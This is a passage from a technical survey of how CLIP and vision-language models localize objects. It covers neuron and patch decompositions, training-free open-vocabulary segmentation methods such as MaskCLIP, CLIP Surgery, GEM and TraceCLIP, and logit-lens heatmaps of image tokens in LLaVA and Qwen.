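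In one test, they replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they did the same to the activations themselves, so that every later layer received the altered values, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components make up for what is missing. They see this as an advantage of the second-order view, since it uncovers roles that self-repair hides. But it also means that removing a neuron, or presumably a patch, with a large contribution may not change the output much.

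To test segmentation, they took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions most strongly matched the vector for each class name, using a separate set for each name. They averaged the neurons' activations at each patch, rescaled the result from 0 to 1, and marked everything above 0.5. The scores on ImageNet-Segmentation are below, along with those of the patch decomposition in both papers.

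| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch decomposition, original paper | 75.2% | 54.5% | 81.6% |
| Patch decomposition, neuron paper | 76.5% | 58.1% | 84.1% |
| Neuron activations, neuron paper | 78.1% | 59.0% | 84.9% |

The neurons score 0.9 points higher on mIoU than the patch decomposition. That gain is small next to the 3.6-point difference between the two results for the patch decomposition, which possibly comes from using different CLIP models. Still, the neurons lead on all three measures. Gandelsman and colleagues think this is because the patch decomposition tends to highlight the distinctive parts of an object, while the neuron heatmaps cover more of it.

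Despite this gain, the neuron heatmap's scores no longer add up to the image's similarity with the text. The heatmap uses raw activations without the attention weights, so a patch can score high even if the class token hardly attends to it. The selection also ignores the sign of the match, so the 200 neurons selected for "cat" could include one that pushes the embedding away from "cat". Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. One of them matches both "yacht" and "cabriolet", which does no harm on photographs with one main object but could mark a parked car as part of a boat in a scene with several objects.

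### Models without a text encoder

The method depends on CLIP's text encoder, and most vision transformers don't have one. Balasubramanian and colleagues extended it to several of these, including DeiT, which learned to classify ImageNet pictures from labels, and DINO, which learned from the same pictures without labels. They also included Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to parts of the image at a time and merge neighbouring patches between layers. Working out the sum by hand for each design would be laborious, so they wrote a program that goes backwards through the recorded computation from the model's final vector. It splits the result of each linear operation into terms and stops at nonlinear operations. The terms add up to the final vector.

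These terms are in the model's own space, where a text vector means nothing. The next step is to train a linear map f for each head and MLP, so that the mapped terms add up to something close to CLIP's embedding of the same image. Training minimizes

average of [1 − cos(Σ_j f_j(c_j), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ_j ‖f_jᵀ f_j − I‖

where c_j is the contribution of component j and z_CLIP is CLIP's embedding. The second part pushes every map towards being orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. Without it, a map could enlarge a feature that the component barely registers. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the maps are to preserve which vectors are longer than others, both within a component and between components, they must all be orthogonal up to one common scale factor.

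Training uses ImageNet images without labels. To test whether the maps keep each component's meaning, TextSpan was run on DeiT's components twice, once with the class vectors of DeiT's own classifier and once with CLIP's text vectors after mapping. On average, 18.5% of the top ten descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8% for one unconstrained map shared by all components and 15.5% for separate maps without the orthogonality term. The constraint helps, but exact agreement is still low enough to cast some doubt on the text label of any single component in these models.

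The heatmap then works as before. The score of token i through component j is the dot product of the text vector and f_j(c_{i,j}). The table gives the segmentation scores and the mIoU of two older methods. These are Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, whose code doesn't support the last two models.

| Model | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Average precision | mIoU, Chefer and colleagues | mIoU, Grad-CAM |
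|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 77.2% | 52.9% | 83.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% |
| DINO | 75.8% | 48.6% | 81.1% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| MaxViT | 71.6% | 42.4% | 72.4% | n/a | 17.1% |
| Swin | 71.4% | 43.4% | 76.2% | n/a | 23.6% |

The decomposition has the highest mIoU for every model. For DeiT, the result is close to the original method's result with CLIP, so the localization doesn't depend on learning from captions. The results for MaxViT and Swin are weaker than their lead over Grad-CAM suggests. If these scores average object and background, even an empty mask can get 37.5%, which is not far below their 42% to 43%. Patch merging probably explains part of this, since each late token in these models covers a larger area.

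The alignment step also complicates the claim that these models localize objects by themselves. DINO was trained without text, so the link between its patches and "cat" comes from CLIP through the trained maps. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained the maps on ImageNet's validation images, some of which may also appear in the segmentation test. The training used no masks or labels, so any benefit from the overlap is likely to be small.

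Balasubramanian and colleagues found that whether a heatmap can focus on the last four attention layers depends on how the model was trained. They replaced each layer's output with its average, one layer at a time, starting from the end. CLIP's accuracy soon fell to zero, as did that of DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on a much larger set of images. The models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were replaced, and for MaxViT the last four layers hardly mattered. Heatmaps for these models therefore have to include many more layers, and the researchers decompose ten for DeiT and DINO, twelve for Swin and twenty for MaxViT.

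### Several classes in one picture

The scores above don't show whether the decomposition can separate a cat from the dog next to it. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) notes that earlier segmentation tests of this kind of method used single-class tasks, and it reports a multi-class one. The test used a version of CLIP built on a ResNet, an older design that uses convolutions instead of attention. A ResNet also adds each layer's output to a running sum, but it then sets all negative numbers to zero, so the sum can't be separated into each layer's contribution. Only the last step, a single attention layer that pools the patches into the image embedding, can be split by head and patch.

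Each head of this layer gives a map of patch scores for a class name, and each neuron in the layer before it gives a map of its activations. Bu and Gandelsman paired neurons with heads, kept the 20,000 pairs that best matched the class name, multiplied the two maps in each pair and added up the products. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of scenes with many labelled categories, this gave an mIoU of 26.2%. Adding up only the head maps gave 24.7%, and adding up only the neuron maps gave 16.5%. MaskCLIP, a method that compares patch outputs with text directly, scored 22.8% on the same model. In their example for "dog", the neuron maps had high values on a cat, and multiplying by the head maps reduced this error.

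The mIoU was 26.2% with 20,000 pairs but only 20.0% with the 100 pairs that best match the class name. Bu and Gandelsman tried ten numbers of pairs between 1 and 25,000. If they chose 20,000 by its score on the test images, the 26.2% includes some tuning on masks, as does the 24.7% for the head maps, which come from the heads of the same pairs. The head-map result is the closest of these to the original patch decomposition.

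All of these numbers are well below the 40.1% they quote for SC-CLIP, which changes the attention inside a vision-transformer CLIP. The models differ as well as the methods, and the ResNet's grid is coarser, with one position for every 32 pixels, compared with every 16 for the vision transformer.

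## Comparing CLIP's patch outputs directly with text

The decomposition measures what each patch adds to the class token. A simpler method ignores the class token and takes the encoder's final vector for each patch, puts it through the same last steps that CLIP applies to the class token, and compares the result with a text. Researchers who mainly want good masks have mostly used this method. They call the task open-vocabulary segmentation because the user can supply any list of class names when running the model.

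### Scoring a patch against several classes

Let z(i) be the vector at patch i after the last layer, and x(i) = P · LN(z(i)) its version in the shared space. If t_k is the text vector for class k, the patch's score for that class is the cosine similarity

s(i,k) = ⟨x(i), t_k⟩ / (‖x(i)‖ · ‖t_k‖)

With several classes, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i,k) = exp(γ · s(i,k)) / Σ_j exp(γ · s(i,j))

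Each patch then gets the class with the highest probability. The constant γ enlarges the small differences between CLIP's similarities. Suppose a patch has similarities of 0.24 with "cat", 0.22 with "dog" and 0.21 with "sofa" (invented numbers). With γ = 50, the value in *TraceCLIP*, the probabilities are 63%, 23% and 14%. With γ = 1, "cat" would get 34%. "Cat" has the highest probability in both cases, so γ matters only if someone also applies a threshold.

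A heatmap for one word compares patches with each other, but this rule compares classes within each patch. It also assigns every patch a class, even if none fits. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (Zhou, Loy and Dai, 2021) shows a teddy bear that its method labels "bedclothes" because the dataset has no class for bears. One remedy is to add the word "background" to the list of classes, as *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) suggests. Another is to count a patch as background when its highest class probability is below a threshold.

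### Why the unmodified vectors do badly

Most of these experiments use ViT-B/16, the "Base" CLIP model with 16-pixel patches. With the unmodified model, Zhou and colleagues measured an mIoU of 9.0% on the 59 classes of PASCAL Context and 4.3% on COCO Stuff, which adds 91 categories such as grass and clouds to COCO's 80 objects.

The heatmaps also tend to be inverted, with higher scores on the background than on the object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, rescaled each heatmap from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average score outside the object from the average score on it. An uninformative heatmap would give a difference near zero, but for ViT-B/16 it was between −17 and −23 points on four datasets. They also tested a method named RCLIP, which appears to simply flip the heatmap's scores, since its differences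 on another CLIP model are exactly the same size as CLIP's with the opposite sign. On PASCAL VOC, photographs with 20 kinds of common object, RCLIP raised mIoU from 17.4% to 37.4%. The patch vectors therefore do contain information about where the object is, even though their cosine similarities with its name are reversed.

Nothing in CLIP's training prevents this. An attention head multiplies each position's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares one position's query with the keys of all positions to get weights, then uses those weights to combine the values. In the last layer, the class token uses the patches' keys and values, but the loss doesn't depend on the patches' own outputs. Zhou and colleagues point out that this layer's query matrix was therefore trained only through the class token.

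Patches in earlier layers affect the loss only through what the class token later collects from them, so a patch needn't describe its own pixels. *CorrCLIPv2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat in a dark cage, whose vector may end up closer to "fence" than to "cat". Some patches even store information about the whole image. Newer models reduce this problem with register tokens, which are extra positions that belong to no patch.

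Researchers disagree about which step of the last layer does the most damage. Li and colleagues blame the attention, which links patches to unrelated regions, and the MLPs, whose outputs they found to be closer to the names of absent classes. The tests in *TraceCLIP* point to the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to the running sum. They averaged the vectors inside each human-drawn box on COCO photographs and checked whether the closest class name was correct. It was correct for 5.2% of the boxes before the last layer, 35.7% with the attention output alone, 15.1% after that output was added to the running sum, and 11.3% after the MLP. So the original attention produces useful local information, which the older content of the sum then hides. Replacing the attention still helps a great deal, as the repairs below show.

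### MaskCLIP: keeping only the values

Zhou and colleagues first tried the usual approach of fine-tuning CLIP's encoder on human-drawn masks. The resulting networks did well on the classes in their training masks but failed on others. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is mainly because fine-tuning breaks the link between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors.

Their alternative, MaskCLIP, leaves all the weights alone and removes the queries and keys from the last layer. Each patch keeps only its own value, which passes through the layer's output matrix and into the shared space. In the notation of the decomposition, with L for the last layer, the new patch vector is

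m(i) = P · Σ_h W_VO(L,h) · z(i,L−1)

This is the patch's direct contribution through the last layer, without the attention weight α. Patches don't receive information from each other in this layer, but the vectors that enter it already contain information mixed across patches by earlier layers.

MaskCLIP raised mIoU from 9.0% to 21.7% on PASCAL Context and from 4.3% to 12.5% on COCO Stuff. Two additions that need no training brought the scores to 25.5% and 14.6%. The first smooths the predictions across patches with similar keys, and the second removes any class whose probability stays below 0.5 everywhere in the image. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the smoothing wrongly labels the whole picture "horse". They also used MaskCLIP's masks to train a separate segmentation network, which scored 31.1% and 18.0%. This uses no human-drawn masks either, but the new network's predictions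 no longer come directly from CLIP's patch outputs.

### CLIP Surgery and GEM: attention between similar patches

MaskCLIP's masks are noisy because each patch gets its label alone. CLIP Surgery, the method of Li and colleagues, lets patches share information again but changes how they choose each other. In place of the comparison between queries and keys, it compares values with values:

softmax(s · V Vᵀ) · V

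V holds the values of all patches and s is the model's own scaling factor. Each patch's output now comes mostly from itself and from patches with similar content. Suppose a patch of plain fur scores 0.10 for "cat", the cat's face 0.30 and the wall 0.02. The new weights for the fur patch are 0.5 on itself, 0.4 on the face, which it resembles, and 0.1 on the wall. Its score therefore rises to 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.002, or about 0.17.

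Li and colleagues run the modified attention in a second path beside the original one. The second path starts partway through the network, takes its inputs from the unmodified layers, and sums the new attention outputs without any MLPs. When several layers were changed, the object scored 7.7 points below the background if the attention was replaced in the original path, but 32.3 points above it with the second path. Changing only the last layer put the object 29.1 points above the background, so most of the improvement comes from that layer.

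Their final step subtracts a weighted average over all the class names from each patch's scores, much like the subtraction of the average heatmap in the decomposition. They added this step because they found that an empty text produced nearly the same spots of noise as real class names. It subtracts the same amount from every class, so it can't change which class scores highest at a patch, and it helps only with heatmaps for single words.

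CLIP Surgery's scores depend heavily on the task. When Li and colleagues made one heatmap for each class present in the image, the mIoU was 55.8% on PASCAL VOC, 46.3% on PASCAL Context and 35.2% on COCO. When the method instead assigned each patch one of the 59 classes in PASCAL Context, the mIoU was 29.3%. On this second task, it scored 21.9% on COCO Stuff and 31.4% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, while MaskCLIP scored 15.3% and 22.7%.

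In *Grounding Everything*, Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023) found that comparing queries with queries or keys with keys worked as well as comparing values with values, or slightly better (43.8% and 43.9% on PASCAL VOC, against 41.9% for values). Their method, GEM, uses all three comparisons. It scales the vectors to length one, sets the sharpness of the softmax from the average length of the image's vectors, repeats the comparison once, then uses the resulting weights to combine the values. Like CLIP Surgery, it runs in a parallel path.

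They attribute the improvement to clustering. Each step replaces a vector with an average of the vectors that resemble it, so similar vectors move towards a common centre. Repeated steps also formed clusters in a simulation with 20 random vectors and a random matrix, so the grouping comes largely from the operation itself, and CLIP's training only determines which patches start out similar. More repetitions make fewer, larger groups, which suits photographs with one or two kinds of object better than crowded scenes.

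Bousselham and colleagues tested the four methods with ViT-B/16 using the same evaluation protocol. The table gives mIoU in percent. ADE20K has 150 classes. OpenImages-V7 has nearly 6,000, and its annotations are labelled points instead of full masks.

| Method | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | ADE20K | OpenImages-V7 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 27.6 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 42.0 |
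| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 50.9 |

The 46.2% for GEM matches the two-repetition result in the GEM paper's comparison of settings, although the paper reports using one repetition throughout. One repetition gave 45.5%, so the ranking doesn't change. A larger CLIP model didn't help, and GEM scored only 28.6% on PASCAL Context with ViT-L/14. Some errors come from the wording of the prompts. The prompt "Vehicle registration plate" also marked the car, and replacing it with two prompts, "Vehicle" and "License plate", reduced the problem.

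### TraceCLIP: using the contributions to find boundaries

*TraceCLIP* (July 2026) also uses the patch-to-class-token contributions, but only from the last layer. On the COCO test with boxes, the class name closest to these contributions was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the final patch vectors. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the box for 65.7% of objects using the contributions and 19.9% using the final patch vectors.

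For labelling every patch, however, the contributions are no better than MaskCLIP's values. Their mIoU averaged 25.6% over five datasets, compared with 26.3% for the values. This is probably because the attention weight mostly affects how strongly a patch responds, which helps to find the object in the image but matters much less when classes compete within one patch.

The method therefore uses the contributions only as a first guess, giving each patch a provisional class and a confidence. It then links every patch to its four neighbours. A link has length 1 if the two patches have the same class, and 1 plus the lower of their two confidences if the classes differ. For example, a link between a cat patch at 0.8 and a sofa patch at 0.6 has length 1.6. The distance between any two patches is the length of the shortest path between them. The last layer compares queries with queries, as in GEM,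 but the method reduces the weights between distant patches before combining the values. As a result, two similar patches on either side of a confident border share less information.

The table gives mIoU in percent for ViT-B/16 on datasets without a background class. SCLIP and ClearCLIP also replace the last layer's attention with comparisons between projections of the same type, such as queries with queries. ClearCLIP also removes that layer's residual connection and MLP. NACLIP increases each patch's attention to neighbouring patches.

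| Method | VOC | Context | COCO Stuff | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 41.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| MaskCLIP | 74.9 | 26.4 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 28.0 |
| SCLIP | 80.4 | 34.2 | 22.4 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 37.1 |
| ClearCLIP | 80.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| NACLIP | 79.7 | 35.2 | 23.3 | 35.5 | 17.4 | 38.2 |
| *TraceCLIP* | 83.1 | 36.6 | 24.6 | 37.0 | 17.5 | 39.8 |

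On three datasets with a background class, it averaged 42.7% and NACLIP averaged 41.4%. The contributions account for a small part of these scores. Query-query attention alone gave 37.5%, and adding the distances raised the score by 2.3 points.

The VOC scores here are much higher than in the GEM comparison because this version ignores all pixels outside the 20 classes. Most of its photographs contain only one or two of those classes, so a method can score well by giving the whole image one correct label. Protocol differences also change scores on the same dataset. MaskCLIP without its additions scores 21.7% on PASCAL Context in its original paper and 26.4% in this table, a larger difference than most gains that newer methods report.

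### Training-free segmentation in 2026

In *Retrieve and Segment*, Aravanis, Stojnić and colleagues (2026) write that progress in open-vocabulary segmentation shows signs of levelling off well below supervised systems. Their February 2026 comparison covers two methods without further training, LPOSS+ and CorrCLIP, and the best supervised system for each dataset. It also covers CAT-Seg, which was trained on 118,000 images with masks but accepts any class name. Scores are mIoU in percent.

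| Method | VOC | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPOSS+ | 62.4 | 37.9 | 22.3 | 38.6 |
| CorrCLIP | 76.4 | 49.9 | 28.8 | 47.9 |
| CAT-Seg | 82.5 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| Best supervised | 90.4 | 87.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

CorrCLIP trails the supervised systems by 14 points on VOC, where the objects are large and few, and by 34 to 37 points on ADE20K and Cityscapes. Its lead over LPOSS+ also comes partly from using a much larger CLIP model, the self-supervised model DINO, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned to outline objects from a huge collection of masks. "Training-free" in this field means that nobody trained the combined system further, so a training-free method can still depend on a model that was trained on masks.

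The gap is easier to interpret when both methods use the same CLIP model. *DCP-CLIP* (2026) trained on COCO Stuff masks with ViT-B/16 and scored 58.1% on PASCAL Context and 32.4% on ADE20K. These scores are 21 and 15 points higher than *TraceCLIP*'s, though the test set-ups may not match exactly.

Training on masks lowers accuracy when the class names are unusual. On OpenImages-V7, Bousselham and colleagues measured 22.5% for OVSeg, which had trained on masks, and 50.9% for GEM. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that CorrCLIPv2, the successor to CorrCLIP, beat mask-trained open-vocabulary methods over 22 datasets from varied domains. CorrCLIPv2 adds a bank of object vectors from unlabelled images, so it can use vectors of cats in other images to help recognise a cat in a cage.

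Their analysis of CLIP also suggests why SAM helps so much. When they allowed each patch to attend only to patches of the same class, segmentation on COCO Stuff improved substantially. Including patches of other classes lowered the score again, even when they added only the most similar ones. Better knowledge of object boundaries therefore fixes much of what goes wrong in the last layer.

Aravanis and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to CLIP-style training on whole images and to the ambiguity of class names. Their method adds a few images with masks and trains a small classifier for each test image. With a newer model, DINOv3, and outlines from SAM, one annotated image per class raised the average score over six datasets from 27.9% to 49.9%, and twenty raised it to 61.9%. Supervised systems averaged 73.4%. The patch vectors evidently held many distinctions that class names alone couldn't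 identify. With a ViT-B/16 model, one image per class raised the average less, from 31.7% to 40.4%.

Averages from other papers are hard to compare with these. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) reports 44.0% for a training-free method that uses the same settings for all datasets, and notes that several competing methods tune theirs for each dataset. If that tuning uses the test masks, it is the implicit supervision that Choe and colleagues warned about.

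### What a modified forward pass costs as evidence

CLIP Surgery uses CLIP's original weights without fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues therefore present it as an explanation of the original CLIP. But it also changes the computation. It compares values with values, which CLIP never does, and the vectors from its second path have no influence on the image embedding. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs masks, but it means the method may not explain why CLIP matched a photograph with "cat".

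In the earlier example, the fur patch rose from 0.10 to 0.17 because the modified attention copied information from the face. This improves the mask, since the fur is part of the cat. But in the original model, the class token may have taken no information from the fur. If CLIP had recognized a pet from the sofa instead, GEM could still outline the cat, and the user would not know that CLIP had used the sofa. The unmodified patch vectors may not show what CLIP relied on either, because CLIP computes them in the last layer and then discards them.

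The decomposition stays closer to the original model because its patch scores are parts of the match that CLIP computed. It makes approximations, but Gandelsman and colleagues could measure how much these reduce accuracy. There is no such check for a modified pass, where a higher mIoU shows only that CLIP's vectors contain enough information to find the object. In *TraceCLIP*, contributions from the original computation score 25.6%, while masks from the altered one score 39.8%.

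## Decoding an object word from a language model's image tokens

The repaired versions of CLIP find objects well, but they change the computation that researchers want to understand. A VLM's language model already has a matrix that turns vectors into words, and researchers can apply it to the image tokens without altering the model. Jiang and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and reached an mIoU of 54.3% on ImageNet-Segmentation, about the same as the patch decomposition of CLIP.

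### The procedure

1. Run the photograph through CLIP's encoder, the projection and the 32 layers of the language model, and store the vector of every image token after every layer. This gives 576 × 32 = 18,432 vectors.
2. Ask LLaVA to name the object in the photograph, for example "cat".
3. Multiply each stored vector by the unembedding matrix and apply the softmax, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
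4. Read off the probability of the object word. If the word consists of several vocabulary tokens, read off one probability for each.
5. For each image token, keep the highest probability that the word reaches in any layer. If the word has several tokens, do this for each one and average the results.
6. Arrange the 576 values in a 24 by 24 grid.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
8. Mark every pixel above a threshold as part of the object.

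Steps 3 to 5 amount to the score

s(i) = (1/|T|) Σ_{v∈T} max_l softmax(W_U · h_l(i))_v

where h_l(i) is the vector of image token i after layer l, and T is the set of vocabulary tokens that make up the word. Suppose that a patch on the cat's back gives "cat" a probability of 0.01 after layer 10, 0.45 after layer 22 and 0.30 after layer 32, and lower values everywhere else. Its score is 0.45.

The stored vectors don't depend on the word, so one pass through the model is enough for heatmaps of "cat", "sofa" and "window". Neo and colleagues suggest that coarse segmentation maps could therefore need almost no extra computation. They also note that LLaVA first crops the picture to a square. The grid covers this square, so anyone comparing it with a human-drawn mask has to crop the mask the same way.

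Step 6 relies on LLaVA's one-to-one match between patches and image tokens. InstructBLIP, the other VLM that Jiang and colleagues studied, has a mapping network with 32 learned queries, each of which can gather information from the whole image. Its image tokens therefore don't correspond to individual patches and can't be arranged in a grid. Jiang and colleagues still decode them to test whether the model represents an object such as a cat, but this can't show where the object is.

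### The layers at which object words appear

Neo and colleagues measured how deep in LLaVA-1.5 the words emerge. They took 170 COCO photographs with a large object, about half the width of the image and a third of its height. At every layer, they counted how many of the object's image tokens had the object's class name as their most probable word. This number peaked, on average, at layer 25.7 of 33 (the 33 presumably includes the input to the first layer). At the peak layer, 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the class name.

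This is a strict test because a token that decodes to "fur" or to the fragment "swe" counts as a failure. A heatmap can succeed even when "cat" isn't the top word, as long as "cat" scores higher on the cat than elsewhere. However, Neo and colleagues used the annotation to pick the best layer for each photograph, so a fixed layer would do worse than 23.7% on the same test.

The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller VLM from another family, gave a best layer of 25.1 out of 29 on average, but only 6.5% of the tokens matched. A few matched in the early layers, which didn't happen in LLaVA. Neo and colleagues think Qwen's adapter, which connects the encoder to the language model, may give the image tokens a better starting point.

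These averages hide a lot of variation. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, decoded image tokens from LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL on photographs with labelled objects and attributes. In their LLaVA examples, tokens on a hat and a bowl decode to "hat" and "bowl" in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" follow later. Tokens on a plate decode to nothing useful until the middle layers, where "plate", "white" and "round" start to appear. The examples cover only five randomly chosen tokens per object, but the hat and the bowl are exceptions to the usual finding that image tokens become readable only after many layers of the language model.

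Veikherman and colleagues also trained a small classifier on each layer's scores to see how well that layer alone could detect an object or an attribute. Detection generally improved towards the upper layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence about materials was already strong in the early layers, while evidence about colours and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6, evidence about objects grew more gradually. They conclude that no single layer works for every model and concept.

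This is the best argument for taking the maximum over layers. It can pick up the hat in an early layer and the plate in a middle one, and nobody has to use masks to choose a layer. The disadvantage is that every background patch gets 32 chances to score high by accident. If a background token had a 1% chance of a false peak in each layer, and the layers were independent, 28% of background tokens would have at least one. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the real number should be lower, but the maximum can only push background scores up. It also compares values from different depths. A probability of 0.4 after layer 5 may not be as reliable as 0.4 after layer 28, because the unembedding matrix was made for the last layer. (The tuned lens tries to correct this with a small trained map for each layer.)

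Reading only the last layer avoids these problems but misses words that appear earlier and then fade. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki read only the last layer, but they first train the model to keep the words there. They found that without this training, the maps often work badly in Qwen2.5-VL.

### How words compete for probability

Since a patch's probabilities sum to one, every other word in the vocabulary affects its score for "cat". Take a patch on the cat's cheek whose vector gives a logit of 6 for "cat", 7 for "fur" and 6.5 for "whiskers". To keep the sums short, suppose that all other words have logits low enough to ignore. Then

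P(cat) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁷ + e^6.5) = 403 / (403 + 1,097 + 665) = 0.19

Now take a blurred patch in the background, where "cat" has a logit of 4 and the next two words have 2 and 1:

P(cat) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.84

With a threshold of 0.5, the mask would include the background and leave out the cheek. This happens because the cheek patch's probability is split among three words that all fit a cat, while the background patch has only one weak candidate.

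The raw logit would put the cheek above the background, but logits from different patches don't share a common zero. Adding 5 to every logit of a patch raises its score for "cat" by 5 and leaves its probabilities unchanged. The table adds a third patch, on a wall, where many logits are high. The numbers are again invented, and the ranks are positions in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Patch | Logit of "cat" | Other words | Probability of "cat" | Rank of "cat" |
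|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's cheek | 6 | "fur" 7, "whiskers" 6.5 | 0.19 | 3 |
| Blurred background | 4 | two words at 2 and 1 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Wall | 6.5 | a comma 12, "the" 11, 300 words at 7 | 0.001 | 303 |

None of the scores puts the cheek first. The raw logit is highest for the wall, while the probability and the rank are best for the background. The rank comes closest to being usable, because a cut-off at rank 100 would keep the cheek and drop the wall. But it would also keep the background, since the rank doesn't show by how much a patch's first word outscores its second.

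High logits for commas and articles do occur in practice. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) decodes image patches at layers 26 to 28 of a VLM's language model and finds that many decode to a comma, "a" or "in" with high probability. It attributes this to a component that the patch vectors share with text in general. Removing this component made the patches decode to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". In a heatmap of probabilities, a refrigerator patch that decodes to a comma would have a low score for "refrigerator" even though its vector contains that information.

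The size of the vectors can also affect the probabilities. The logit lens usually includes a normalization that, among other things, divides each vector by its overall size. Jiang and colleagues omit this normalization from their printed formula, although their code may apply it. Without the division, larger vectors give larger logits and therefore more extreme probabilities. Neo and colleagues note that image tokens typically enter the language model with much larger vectors than text tokens. Halving all the logits of the blurred patch, for example, would lower its probability for "cat" from 0.84 to 0.63 but leave "cat" in first place.

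Veikherman and colleagues give the most direct evidence that ranks are a better score than probabilities. They define a word's rank at an image token as one plus the number of vocabulary tokens with a higher logit, and score an object by the share of the vocabulary that ranks below its name. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish tokens inside an object's bounding box from tokens outside it. ROC-AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen token inside a box scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranks reached an ROC-AUC of 0.90 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.81 on Qwen2.5-VL. Probabilities, scored as Jiang and colleagues do, reached 0.53 and 0.58.

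Some of the gap may come from keeping the layers apart, however, because the rank method gives the classifier one score per layer, while the probability method gives it only the highest value over all layers and tokens in the region. Discarding the other tokens in the region is probably not the cause, since ranks still reached about 0.87 on LLaVA-1.6 in a development test that used only the highest-scoring token in each layer. The comparison also used classifiers trained on labelled boxes and didn't measure outlines, so it doesn't show that a heatmap of ranks would have a higher IoU.

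To score an attribute such as "yellow", Veikherman and colleagues compare its rank only with those of the ten other colours on their list. A patch of a yellow car can then decode to "car" first without lowering its score for "yellow". With a separate classifier for each colour, this gave 0.97 on LLaVA-1.6, compared with 0.79 for probabilities. The same restriction could help with objects when someone knows which classes might be in the picture. For example, comparing "cat" only with "dog" and "sofa" would stop "fur" and "whiskers" from lowering the score for "cat".

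### Words that consist of several tokens

Many object names are split into several tokens, and the logit lens gives a separate probability for each, so the probabilities must be combined. Jiang and colleagues take the highest probability among the word's tokens to decide whether an object is in the picture, but the mean to segment it. They don't explain the difference. *CircuitProbe* (2025), a study of how video language models process visual input, sums the probabilities. Feucht and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only single-token names.

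Within one heatmap, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so both give the same pattern and the choice between them matters only with a fixed threshold. Taking the highest value can give a different pattern. None of these rules works well for a name like "hot dog", as this invented example of two patches shows.

| Rule | Patch on a hot dog ("hot" 0.30, "dog" 0.25) | Patch on a dog ("hot" 0.001, "dog" 0.60) |
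|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The animal scores higher for "hot dog" under every rule because a patch can score well on one token alone. Jiang and colleagues mention this kind of noise as a limitation of their method, since some tokens occur in many different words.

Taking the square root of the product of the probabilities would require both tokens to be likely, and would give the hot dog 0.27 and the animal 0.02. But this rule would fail on words that the tokenizer splits into fragments. A model about to write "sweater" has to produce "swe" first, and the rest of the word becomes likely only at the next position. This may be why Neo and colleagues saw "swe" on the sweater patches. If such a patch gives "swe" a probability of 0.5 and the remaining piece almost none, the highest value is 0.5, the mean is 0.25, and the square root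 of the product is close to zero. Names made of several words may therefore need a different rule from names split into fragments.

The result also depends on whether the maximum over layers or the mean over the word's pieces comes first. If "swe" peaks at 0.5 after layer 25 and the rest of the word peaks at 0.3 after layer 27, and each is near zero at the other's peak, taking the maximum first gives 0.4 and taking the mean first gives about 0.25. The wording of the segmentation method suggests taking the maximum first.

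To erase objects from the model's captions, Jiang and colleagues instead run the whole object name through the language model and take the hidden vector at its last token, which can combine information from both "hot" and "dog". A heatmap could in principle compare image tokens with such a vector, but it would no longer show vocabulary probabilities.

### Choosing the word

Most segmentation tests supply the name of the object. Jiang and colleagues instead let LLaVA generate it, so their method needs only the photograph. The generated word is also likely to be one the model commonly uses. ImageNet's class names can be as specific as a dog breed, and the heatmap for a rare name might be weak even if the patches clearly show a dog.

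But the score then depends on naming as well as localization. If LLaVA calls a teapot a vase, the heatmap shows where the patches decode to "vase". That heatmap may still cover the teapot and count as correct, because the masks in ImageNet-Segmentation separate the object from the background regardless of its class. In a crowded scene, LLaVA might name an object other than the masked one, and a perfect heatmap for that name would score zero.

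Small differences in wording can change the scores a lot. For one photograph of a parked airliner, the highest probability over all layers and image tokens of InstructBLIP was 57% for "airplane" but 19% for "plane". Jiang and colleagues tested this effect more widely by using COCO's masks to label each patch with its correct class and checking whether that class was among the logit lens's top predictions.

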